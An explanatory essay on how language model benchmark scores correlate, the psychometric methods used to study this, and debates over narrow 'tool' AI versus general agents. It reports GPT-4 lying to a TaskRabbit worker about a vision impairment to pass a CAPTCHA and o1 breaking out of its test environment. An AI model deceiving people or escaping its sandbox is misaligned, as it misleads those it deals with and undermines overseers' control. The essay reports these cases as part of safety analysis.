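# How strongly language model capabilities rise together, and whether useful narrow AI is possible

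## What benchmark correlations and factors measure

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model that does well on a test of mathematics usually also does well on tests of law, programming and general knowledge, so a single number per model captures much of the difference between strong and weak models. This matters for AI safety because many people hope for narrow systems, which would be very good at one useful job, such as designing proteins or finding bugs in software, but too incompetent elsewhere to do much damage. Such systems are unlikely if skills have to rise together, but may be possible if skills do so only because of the kinds of models companies have chosen to build.

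The tools for studying the regularity come mostly from psychology, which developed them for human intelligence tests.

### From training to a table of scores

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The text includes recipes, court judgments and computer code. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that such text records the results of human thinking, from political argument to mathematical reasoning, so a network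 that gets better at predicting the text also gets better at modelling those results.

After pretraining, developers choose more deliberately what to train the model to do. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scorer may compare the final result of a mathematics problem with an answer key, or run the code if the task is to write software.

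A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score models. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, GSM8K has arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, MATH has competition math problems, HumanEval has short programming exercises, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers. It is an imperfect measure of skill because test questions leak into training text and answer keys contain mistakes. Kearns also cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, sharply changed the results. The statistics below pool many flawed tests, partly to infer capabilities from benchmark scores.

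Scores from many models on many benchmarks form a score matrix, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Real score matrices have many empty cells. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but has scores for only 246 of the 546 cells. The empty cells follow a pattern, because early models were never tested on benchmarks that appeared later, and companies stop reporting old benchmarks for new models. Only 19 of the 39 models had scores on all five benchmarks listed above.

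### Correlation and the positive manifold

To calculate the Pearson correlation, r, between two columns of the matrix, we standardize each score by subtracting its column's mean and dividing by the column's standard deviation (its typical spread). We then multiply each model's two standardized scores and average the products across models. The result ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 when no straight line helps to predict one score from the other. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in one column that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.73 leaves almost half the variance unaccounted for.

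Rank correlation applies the same arithmetic to the models' ranks instead of their scores. Suppose four models score 20, 40, 60 and 95 on one test and 50, 51, 53 and 90 on another. Both tests rank the models in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, while the Pearson correlation is 0.89 because the points don't fall on a straight line. Rank correlation is safer when scores bunch near the top of a scale or when one extreme model could drive the result. Both coefficients depend only on differences between models. If every model gained 30 points on a test, its correlations with the other tests would not change.

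When every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. The English psychologist Charles Spearman drew attention to it in 1904, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. At a boys' preparatory school, he compared pupils' rankings in classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and the ability to tell pitches apart. All fifteen correlations between these six measures were positive, ranging from 0.40 (pitch with music) to 0.83 (classics with French), with an average of about 0.61. Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He also noted that the school's best musician did not rank at all high intellectually, and that a correlation allows for such cases and gives an estimate of how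 common they should be.

He also met a trap that returns with language models. In one small group the raw correlation between intelligence and sharpness of the senses was −0.25, as if the duller people had the keener senses. Age was interfering, since it correlated strongly with both. Spearman's remedy was what statisticians now call a partial correlation. If r(xy) is the correlation of interest, and r(xz) and r(yz) are the correlations of each variable with the nuisance z, the correlation with z held constant is

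(r(xy) − r(xz)·r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)).

After he corrected for measurement error and age, the correlation changed from −0.25 to +0.41. He noted that the group was too small for either figure to be very reliable, but the reversal shows how much a third variable can distort a correlation. For language models, release date and size are the obvious variables that could do this.

### Components and factors

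Principal component analysis condenses a table of correlations that is too large to take in at a glance. It standardises the scores on each test to a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first component. Its weights form an eigenvector of the correlation matrix, meaning that multiplying the matrix by them returns the same weights multiplied by one number, the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue equals the variance of the weighted sum. The second component is the weighted sum that accounts for the most remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the first, and further components are found in the same way until no variance remains. With k tests, the eigenvalues add up to k, so an eigenvalue of 4.5 from five tests means that the component accounts for 90% of the variance.

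A test's loading on a component measures how strongly the two are related. Researchers report loadings in two ways, and confusing them can lead to serious misreadings. Krakauer reports the raw weights, which are between 0.44 and 0.46 for his five core benchmarks. Other researchers multiply the weights by the square root of the eigenvalue, which turns them into correlations between test and component. Converted this way, Krakauer's loadings are between 0.93 and 0.98.

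Small tables of scores can produce large components by chance. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, guards against this. It shuffles each column separately, which keeps each benchmark's scores but removes any link between benchmarks. It then recomputes the eigenvalues and repeats the process thousands of times. A component counts only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones. For the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer found a first eigenvalue of 4.50, against a 95th percentile of 2.06 in the shuffled data. The second eigenvalue was 0.35, against 1.48, so only the first component counts.

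With five tests, the threshold was an eigenvalue of 2.06, or 41% of the variance, even though shuffling had removed every real relation between the tests. When Krakauer moved to six benchmarks, the number of models with complete scores fell to nine and the threshold rose to 2.91, or 49%. A first component that explains 45% of the variance is informative in a sample of thousands of people but close to worthless in a table of ten models. An older rule of thumb, which keeps any component with an eigenvalue above 1, is too generous. In the nine-model table it would have kept a second component at 1.49, although shuffled data reach 1.92.

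Factor analysis looks similar and answers a slightly different question. It treats each test score as the sum of a shared part and a part peculiar to that test:

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of a model's scores, f is its position on one or more hidden factors, L contains the loadings, and e is the part of each score specific to that test, including measurement error. With one factor, the predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For Spearman's schoolboys, the loadings are about 0.96 for classics and 0.65 for music. Their product is 0.62, and the observed correlation was 0.63. Six loadings reproduce the fifteen correlations between the six tests fairly well. If the correlations within a group of tests are consistently higher or lower than predicted, there is a residual dimension, a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that remains after accounting for the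 general factor.

In exploratory factor analysis, researchers let the data determine all the loadings. In confirmatory factor analysis, they fix some loadings at zero beforehand and check whether the factor model still reproduces the correlations.

Component analysis has no error term e. Kearns expresses it mathematically as the factor model with the error set to zero, so the quirks of individual tests end up in the components. The two methods can give very different shares of variance for the first component and the general factor. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) ran both methods on the same four cognitive tests in a very large British sample. The first principal component accounted for 55% of the variance, and the general factor accounted for 40%. Correcting the scores for age and sex reduced the factor's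 share to 32%.

The most common yardstick in the field is the share of variance in human intelligence tests explained by the general factor, known as g. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, say this share is usually 40 to 60%, and Krakauer gives the same range for the first component. A figure for language models is comparable only if it was calculated by the same method, and even then it depends on the choice of tests and test-takers.

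### Ability minus difficulty

Correlations between columns need models that took the same tests, and score matrices have few of those. Item response theory gets round the problem by starting from single questions. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and the chance of a right answer is a logistic function of the gap between them:

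P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above, and falls to 27% when it is one unit below. More complex versions add a slope, which reflects how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and a floor for guessing, which is 25% on a four-option question. If all the questions on a benchmark are about equally hard, the same curve gives the expected score on the whole benchmark.

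*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The researchers had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, but the method can compare a model tested only on hard benchmarks with one tested only on easy ones, through other models whose tests overlap with both. Only differences on the scale have meaning, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the researchers set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday common sense.

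The curve also explains why benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Two models one unit apart score 62% and 38% on a test whose difficulty lies midway between them. On a test four units easier, they score 98.9% and 97.1%, and a few faulty answer keys can obscure the difference. Scores on the easier test no longer vary enough between models to show a reliable correlation with other tests.

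Every index of this type gives each model a single ability, so it produces a single ranking whether or not capability is one-dimensional. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do, but they assumed a single ability for simplicity. Evidence for or against this assumption has to come from benchmarks on which models score well above or below what the curve predicts.

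### What a large first component restates

Suppose that k tests all correlate with one another at the same value r. Each row of the correlation matrix then contains a single 1 and k − 1 copies of r, so equal weights on all the tests form an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is the row total, 1 + (k − 1)r. Every other eigenvalue is 1 − r. Dividing by k gives the first component's share of the variance:

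r + (1 − r)/k.

Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac, in a study of 591 language models, found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. If five tests all correlate at 0.73, the first eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 3.92, so the first principal component accounts for 78% of the total variance. A common factor accounts for 73%, the same as the correlation. The component's share is five points higher because it also includes some test-specific variance.

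| Correlation between every pair of tests | First component, 5 tests | First component, 20 tests | Common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| 0.40 | 52% | 43% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 68% | 62% | 60% |
| 0.73 | 78% | 74% | 73% |
| 0.80 | 84% | 81% | 80% |

Real correlations are never all equal, but with the average correlation in place of r, the formula still gives a minimum for the first component's share of the variance. For Spearman's six school measures, whose correlations average 0.61, that minimum is 68%. If the first component of a human battery of ten tests has a share of 40 to 60%, the average correlation is at most 0.33 to 0.56. Positive correlations also guarantee a general factor. By a theorem in linear algebra, when all the correlations in a table are positive (a positive manifold), every test loads positively on the first component. A positive manifold and a first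 component of 78% are therefore mostly the same finding.

The size of the component also doesn't show what produced it. A correlation table with 0.73 in every cell could arise because one hidden quantity affects all the tests. It could equally arise because each test draws at random on 73% of a large stock of unrelated ingredients, so that any two tests share most of what they use. Psychologists have long faced this ambiguity. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric" g, the statistical regularity, from "psychological" g, a single capacity that would explain it. Conway and colleagues similarly ask whether g causes the correlations or results from them. A 2021 review, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, calls g a universal finding across test batteries but says the cause of the covariation is still a mystery. What would count as a cause in language models is a separate dispute.

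A more important limit for narrow AI is that a component describes only differences among the models in the table. Nearly all of these are general-purpose models, which developers trained on broad data and sell for unrelated tasks. If the table instead contained four programs, each scoring perfectly on one of four tests and zero on the other three, every correlation between tests would be −1/3. The positive manifold would disappear even though the tests were the same. The history of chess and Go computers shows that such narrow programs exist, but they are not tested on MMLU.

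### Four things that "narrow" and "dangerous" can mean

Discussions of narrow AI often slide between the way developers made a system, what it can do, and what harm it could cause.

Narrow training describes how a model was made, and a model trained this way can still have broad abilities. In 2023, Meta released Code Llama, a specialist model it made by training its general model Llama 2 further on hundreds of billions of tokens, most of them program code. Code Llama could still answer ordinary questions in English, because pretraining had supplied that ability and the later training did not remove it.

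Whether an AI system is narrow depends on what the finished system can do. A narrow system is competent in one domain and incompetent in most others. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is fully narrow because it can only choose among legal moves on a Go board.

A narrow system can have a dangerous domain capability, meaning skill in one field that could itself enable serious harm. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had reversed the scoring in MegaSyn, their program for proposing new medicines, so that it rewarded toxicity. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. MegaSyn cannot plan a purchase or write an email, but a person who can do those things could still misuse it.

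Dangerous general competence means broad skill, including planning and acting across domains, that would let a system cause serious harm outside its assigned task. OpenAI's GPT-4 showed this kind of skill in a test before its release in 2023, though it was too weak to cause serious harm. It had to get past a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. With some prompting from the testers, it contacted a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. A system that could only play Go, like AlphaGo, could not have sought a person's help with the puzzle or answered his question.

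## The main views on general ability and on narrow AI

People in the debate about narrow AI disagree about why language models' benchmark scores rise together and about whether anyone should be building such broad systems. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second, although people often argue against narrow AI as if it did.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham described two possible explanations in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. He wrote it in late 2025, just after Google released its Gemini 3 model with leading scores on nineteen benchmarks.

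In what he calls the deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes completely different work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them.

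Burnham finds precedents for both the contingent world and the deep world. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go, and asking it to do anything else made no sense, as we would expect in the contingent world. A few years later, models that had only learned to predict the next token of largely unsorted web text overtook specialised programs on one language task after another. This result looked more like the deep world, because nobody had trained the models for each skill separately.

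Benchmark scores look nearly the same in the deep and contingent worlds because the factor model x = Lf + e fits both. The factor f is an ability in the deep world, but could be a budget in the contingent one. If a company with twice the money buys twice as much data for mathematics, programming and so on, its models will beat a poorer company's models on every test, and a factor analysis will find one large factor. The two worlds produce different scores only when somebody changes one thing at a time. Extra work on mathematics alone would raise scores in law and programming in the deep world, but not in the contingent one.

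Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent world. His component analysis found a small second pattern that distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models as good at working as agents but less good at advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic has chosen to work on. He calls this weak evidence and gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised data, such as practice environments for reinforcement learning in particular industries. But developers might be getting excellent transfer between tasks even while they spend this money. A better test would use a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data. If scores on it still followed general capability, the deep world would look more likely. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks on which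 the top models do badly get more attention, which would bias any collection of unusual tests.

Burnham expects models in the contingent world to keep improving across the board as long as investment grows, but with little help from generalisation: "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." A developer who wanted a model to be good only at chemistry could therefore stop paying for improvements in other areas.

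### Three older explanations from psychology

Psychologists have argued about the same pattern in human test scores for more than a century, and they have proposed more than two explanations. Spearman proposed a common cause. By 1927 he had developed this idea into a theory that general intelligence is a stable trait that can't be observed directly but gives rise to the scores, as summarised in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"* (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022). *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares this kind of factor to temperature. If several mediocre thermometers hang side by side in many different places, their readings correlate because temperature drives them all. An economic index, by contrast, summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause their success. General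 capability would be like temperature in the deep world and like an index in the contingent world. Van der Maas and colleagues' main objection to the common cause is that a hundred years of research has produced no agreement on what it is. Candidates have included brain size, working memory and the brain's processing speed.

Godfrey Thomson challenged Spearman in 1916. He proposed that the mind contains a very large number of small elements, which he called bonds, and that every test draws on a sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. The arithmetic is short. Suppose that the bonds vary independently from person to person, that all of them matter equally, and that test A uses a random fraction p of them and test B a random fraction q. The tests then share a fraction pq of all the bonds, and their correlation is

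pq / √(pq) = √p · √q.

A single common factor gives the same formula, with √p and √q as the two loadings. Spearman's loadings of 0.96 for classics and 0.65 for music could therefore mean that classics uses 92% of the bonds and music uses 42%, without any general ability. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that on this view the positive manifold is an artefact of measurement, and would disappear if psychologists could make tests that each measured just one thing.

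Thomson never said what the bonds were, which Conway and colleagues regard as his theory's great weakness. Their own version, process overlap theory, names some of them. Different questions draw on different mixtures of verbal, spatial and other specific processes. Many kinds of question also need attention processes, such as holding a goal in mind and filtering out distractions, but no single process is necessary for every question. A strong process can make up for a weak one only within the same domain. If a person has a 90% chance of managing the verbal side of a question and a 50% chance of managing the attention it demands, the chance of a right answer is 45%, and even perfect verbal skill would raise it only to 50%. Widely shared processes can therefore limit performance on many tests at once without amounting to a general ability.

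In the third explanation, mutualism, abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow. Language helps a child to reason, for example, and reasoning helps the child to learn more language. Van der Maas and colleagues took their equations from ecology, where they describe species that benefit from each other's presence:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from ability j, with the sum running over all the other abilities. Setting the growth to zero gives the final level:

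xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Under mutualism, each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others. If ten abilities have limits that are equally variable and uncorrelated across people, and every M is 0.05, any two of the abilities will correlate at 0.21. If every M is 0.08 instead, the correlation is 0.58, which is higher than human tests usually show, even though each pair of abilities is only weakly linked. When the links are equal, mutualism implies the same table of correlations as a single factor with equal loadings, so no analysis of the table could distinguish between the two models.

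The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that mutualism should produce low correlations between abilities in small children, because those abilities have had little time to help each other, whereas the general factor is stable from about the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. Researchers could test language models in a similar way by checking whether the correlations between skills strengthen during training.

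The three explanations have different consequences for narrow AI. If there is a common cause, a system with enough of it to excel at one task will be good at the others too. If Thomson was right, the result depends on what share of the bonds the task uses. A system that had only the bonds for a test using 40% of the stock would also have about 40% of those any other test requires, so it would be partly competent at almost everything. Mutualism makes narrow systems possible but weak. In the example with M at 0.08 and equal limits, an ability that grows along with nine others reaches 3.6 times the level it would reach alone. A developer who left out the other nine would therefore give up most of the performance, even though no single general ability lies behind it. A specialist loses nothing only if the links between abilities are purely contingent.

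### Intelligence or achievement

A general factor could reflect either how well models think or how much they have learned. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, raised this question about the factor they found in 591 models. Gignac had earlier defined an AI system's intelligence by its performance on novel tasks. A high score on tasks similar to many in the system's training may be evidence only of achievement, just as a pupil who has worked through every past paper can pass an exam without being able to solve an unfamiliar problem. Ilić and Gignac therefore called their factor "artificial general ability", which allows for both explanations. They were also reluctant to call it general intelligence because none of their twelve tests was spatial.

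Ilić and Gignac took up a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman issued in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson's engineers had built it for *Jeopardy!* questions, and Detterman expected it to do badly at reasoning. He proposed that experts in human intelligence write a new battery of tests for computers. At the first level, engineers could supply data and algorithms after learning what the tests were, much as Watson's engineers had done. At the second, the computer would have to use the programs it already had, and only success at that level would count as true intelligence. Ilić and Gignac thought that language models might have met the second challenge to some extent, since developers are not supposed to train them on the benchmarks. But the models of early 2024 often failed to apply what they had learned to new cases and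 made mistakes that people easily avoid, and the two researchers left the question open.

If the general factor in language model capabilities measures achievement, meaning what models have learned from training, then a model's breadth would come from the breadth of its training, and narrower training should produce a narrower model. This fits better with the view that capabilities rise together only because of how models happen to be trained. If the factor measures intelligence, it would extend to tasks that nobody trained the model to do, including dangerous ones.

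### The safety case for tools

Ilić and Gignac adopt a definition of "artificial general intelligence" as the positive correlations between tests, so even weak systems can have it. In most discussions of AI safety, the term, shortened to AGI, means high ability across nearly all tasks. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks this is too vague. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) defines AGI by three properties: autonomy (the capacity to act independently), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to adapt), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the best humans.

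Aguirre thinks the danger lies in this combination. It makes people so effective and so unlike ordinary software, and a machine that had it could replace them altogether. Companies and governments are racing to build AGI because they expect it to give them power, but he argues that it would take power from them, since nobody can control a system they can neither understand nor predict. He wants governments to prevent AGI from being developed by capping the computation developers may use to train and run AI systems. Under his proposal, developers of systems that combined the three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while makers of more limited systems would be legally protected from strict liability.

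Plenty of AI would remain legal under Aguirre's proposal. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, describes systems with only one of the three properties (autonomy, generality and high capability) as the least worrying. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable, and AlphaGo was capable but narrow and easy to control. Systems with two are more useful and more dangerous, and would need careful management. For example, Aguirre would permit a very capable general system that only answers questions, and general systems that stay at roughly human level. He also suggests building larger systems from AI components and ordinary software, so that people can follow what the parts are doing and no single part comes close to AGI.

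His "Tool AI" is therefore a broader category than narrow AI. A tool may be general as long as people keep control of it. His standard for control requires people to make the important decisions themselves. Wherever a system acts by itself, its makers must state the probability of failure and justify that number, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. He hopes that mathematical proofs about software will eventually supply some of those guarantees.

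Aguirre's other main claim is that tools can deliver nearly everything people want from AI. Many of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are already much narrower than a chatbot. "To do better nuclear physics, we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", he writes, because the world already has nuclear physicists, who could use better tools. He concedes that cures for some diseases would take longer, which he considers a real drawback. But he argues that if AGI offers something tools can't, people can still build it later, once they know how to do so safely, whereas a disaster might be permanent. He also expects tools to bring serious problems, including fraud, job losses and help for people who want to make weapons. He thinks society can probably manage these, at least while tools remain about as powerful as the best systems of early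 2025.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, but they write in its online supplement, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, that narrowly focused AI can speed up medical research without anyone building a smarter-than-human general system. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), the physician Emilia Javorsky goes further and argues that the promise that superintelligence will cure cancer is false, and that companies use it to justify a dangerous race.

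### The case that specialists perform better

Aguirre asks society to give something up for safety. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) think that specialisation needs no sacrifice, because specialists are better. One of the four researchers is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who has long criticised the idea that language models will lead to human-level AI.

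Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans have general intelligence. They argue that evolution shaped people for a small set of tasks that mattered to survival, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, but it is not hard to write a program that beats him easily. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans are bad at chess, and that Carlsen is just much less bad than other people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to this argument in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They think it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three, so they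 can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The core of the case for specialisation is that the same limits apply to machines. The "No Free Lunch" theorem shows that no single learning method works best on every problem. The assumptions that help a method on some problems make it worse on others. A system that spreads a fixed amount of computation over more tasks also has less for each.

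Training a model on several tasks at once can help when the tasks have something in common, but it can also harm performance, which machine-learning researchers call negative transfer. Each training example shifts the model's parameters in the direction that would reduce the model's error on that example. If examples from two tasks push the same parameter in opposite directions, progress on one task undoes progress on the other. Developers of some large models avoid this conflict by sending each query to only part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues treat this design as an admission that breadth depends on specialisation inside the model, although the model as a whole remains broad.

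Their favourite example of a specialist is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system trained both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry could match a dedicated system at proteins unless it contained something like that specialist. They accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods which exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. They take it to mean that engineers will need to know less and less about proteins, but they think a system that has to predict protein shapes will still do better if it concentrates on proteins.

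Goldfeder and colleagues want to build "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at any human task and could also learn useful tasks that are beyond people. They would measure it by how fast it picks up new skills. Each finished specialist might be narrow, but the process that produced it would be extremely general, so their goal is not narrow AI in Aguirre's sense. Their argument is not about safety.

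### Why sceptics expect general agents to win

Sceptics about narrow AI doubt that specialised systems and tools can compete with general systems that act on their own. Their main evidence on breadth is that general language models overtook the specialised programs that once led in many language tasks. Epoch AI notes that specialised models still existed in late 2025, including some of OpenAI's and Cursor's models for programming, but that most leading models at least tried to do everything. Sceptics can accept the No Free Lunch theorem because it covers every possible problem, including endless problems with no pattern, while the problems that people pay to solve may have enough in common for one system to be the best at most of them.

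The other half of the sceptics' case concerns autonomy. Around 2011, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to take it. In Karnofsky's terms, a tool finds the action that would best serve some purpose and reports it, while an agent finds the action and carries it out. Since programmers can usually separate finding an action from carrying it out, he thought they could leave out the second step.

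Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, answered him in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016. The pressure to turn tools into agents comes from users and developers. Branwen observes that people would rather be driven to their destination than get excellent directions. Human supervision also takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. If a job takes an AI nine minutes and a human checker one, removing the checker saves 10% of the time. If a better AI does its part in 54 seconds, the checker takes more than half of the total time, and removing the checker more than doubles the speed. The checker may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, human players at first added a good deal by choosing among the moves that the programs suggested. Branwen writes that from about 2007, human mistakes increasingly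 decided games, and some were as trivial as a misplaced click.

Branwen's more original claim is that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more convenient, because a system that can choose what to do can also choose how to learn. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within 1% of the possible range. It would need a hundred or more experiments if the temperatures were random, but only seven if it always tested the middle of the remaining range. AlphaGo is a larger example. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which brought it to the level of a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game had contained. Branwen also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool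 where action is useless and beat it where action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it shouldn't act.

Stuart Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion in *Tools want to become agents* by considering the advice a tool would give. If someone asks a very capable AI tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to let the AI pursue the goal.

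Yudkowsky and Soares update the argument for language models in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another part of their online supplement. They argue that training models to succeed at longer and harder tasks makes them behave more like agents, even when nobody asks for it. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. By 2025, companies were also building agents on purpose, because users wanted them and investors were excited.

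Branwen expects regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow this shift in places, but not to remove the pressure behind it. Eric Drexler disagrees. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he accepted that agency has benefits but argued that collections of specialised AI services would still win economically.

Branwen's argument is mostly about autonomy, which is only one of Aguirre's three properties. An AI that chooses its own Go moves and training games is an agent, but still completely narrow. So sceptics also need their argument about breadth to show that narrow systems will lose out.

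### The argument that joins the two questions

The strongest conclusion about narrow AI is that it can't be both useful and safe. The positive manifold seems to offer a way to prove this, in five steps:

1. Capabilities co-vary across models.
2. They do so because of a shared ability.
3. Strong performance at a valued task therefore needs that ability.
4. That ability is what makes a system dangerous.
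5. So useful narrow AI without danger is impossible.

Hardly anyone denies that the capabilities of general-purpose models rise together, but people disagree about how strongly. In the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Aguirre describes intelligence as having many dimensions, with correlations that are imperfect and may be quite different in AI than in people. Tables of benchmark scores are the right evidence for how strong the pattern is, provided that researchers account for newer and larger models doing better on everything.

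The same tables can't establish the second step, because sampling, mutualism and spending can all produce the correlations that a shared ability would. The step is false if Thomson's theory or mutualism is right, or if we live in Burnham's contingent world. Transfer experiments, in which researchers train a model in one domain and test it in others, are much more informative. Gains that spread to distant subjects would count against the contingent world, though mutualism could explain them as well as a shared ability could. A lack of transfer would be harder to interpret. The training might have improved only the part of the score that is specific to one test, as when a student memorises the answers, and left a real shared ability unchanged.

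Step three is the weakest because it treats a pattern in how existing models differ as a requirement for every system that anyone could build. Among ordinary cars, speed, comfort and quietness all tend to rise with price, but a racing car is fast, cramped and loud. Goldfeder and colleagues reject step three outright, as does Drexler. Aguirre must reject it for at least some valuable tasks, and so must Yudkowsky and Soares if narrow AI can speed up medicine. Sceptics of narrow AI could instead make a weaker claim, that a specialist can do the job but a general system will soon do it better. Researchers can test either version by comparing specialists with general models on the same task, or by removing other abilities from a general model and checking whether the useful one remains.

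Aguirre disagrees with the sceptics most clearly on the fourth step. He thinks ability is only one of the things that make a system dangerous, and would allow a brilliant general system that only answered questions. Branwen, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a system won't stay passive for long. Testing this step requires evidence about how capable systems behave when people restrict what they can do, and whether companies keep those restrictions once they cost money. The step is also incomplete, since narrow systems can be dangerous in their own way, but this gap doesn't support the case for safe narrow AI.

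Even if the first four steps were all true, the conclusion would still need an assumption about amounts. Useful and safe AI is impossible only if every task worth doing requires at least as much shared ability as it takes to make a system dangerous. If designing a battery takes less general ability than running a large criminal scheme, a developer could work in the gap between the two levels. Aguirre's willingness to allow general systems at human level depends on such a gap. Its size has to be measured, and may differ greatly from one task to another.

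A sceptic could also argue from demand, without assuming a shared ability. On this argument, a safe specialist is possible in the contingent world, but customers want one product that does everything, so companies keep adding abilities until the product is dangerous. The argument depends on what buyers will accept, how much worse or more expensive a specialist would be, and whether governments impose limits like those Aguirre proposes. Correlations between benchmarks don't affect it.

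## How much of the difference between models one factor explains

In published estimates, a single factor explains from about 66% to more than 90% of the variation in benchmark scores. Researchers also disagree about whether one, two or three factors are needed to explain the scores. Every large table of scores they have analysed contains a strong general factor, so most of the disagreement comes from their choice of tests, models and statistical methods.

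### The first estimates

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of test results from Stanford University. The models were released between 2020 and early 2023. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers chose the number of factors using the Hull method, which stops adding factors when the improvement in fit no longer justifies the extra complexity. This gave three factors: comprehension (33% of the variance); language modelling, or predicting the next word in ordinary text (31%); and reasoning (17%).

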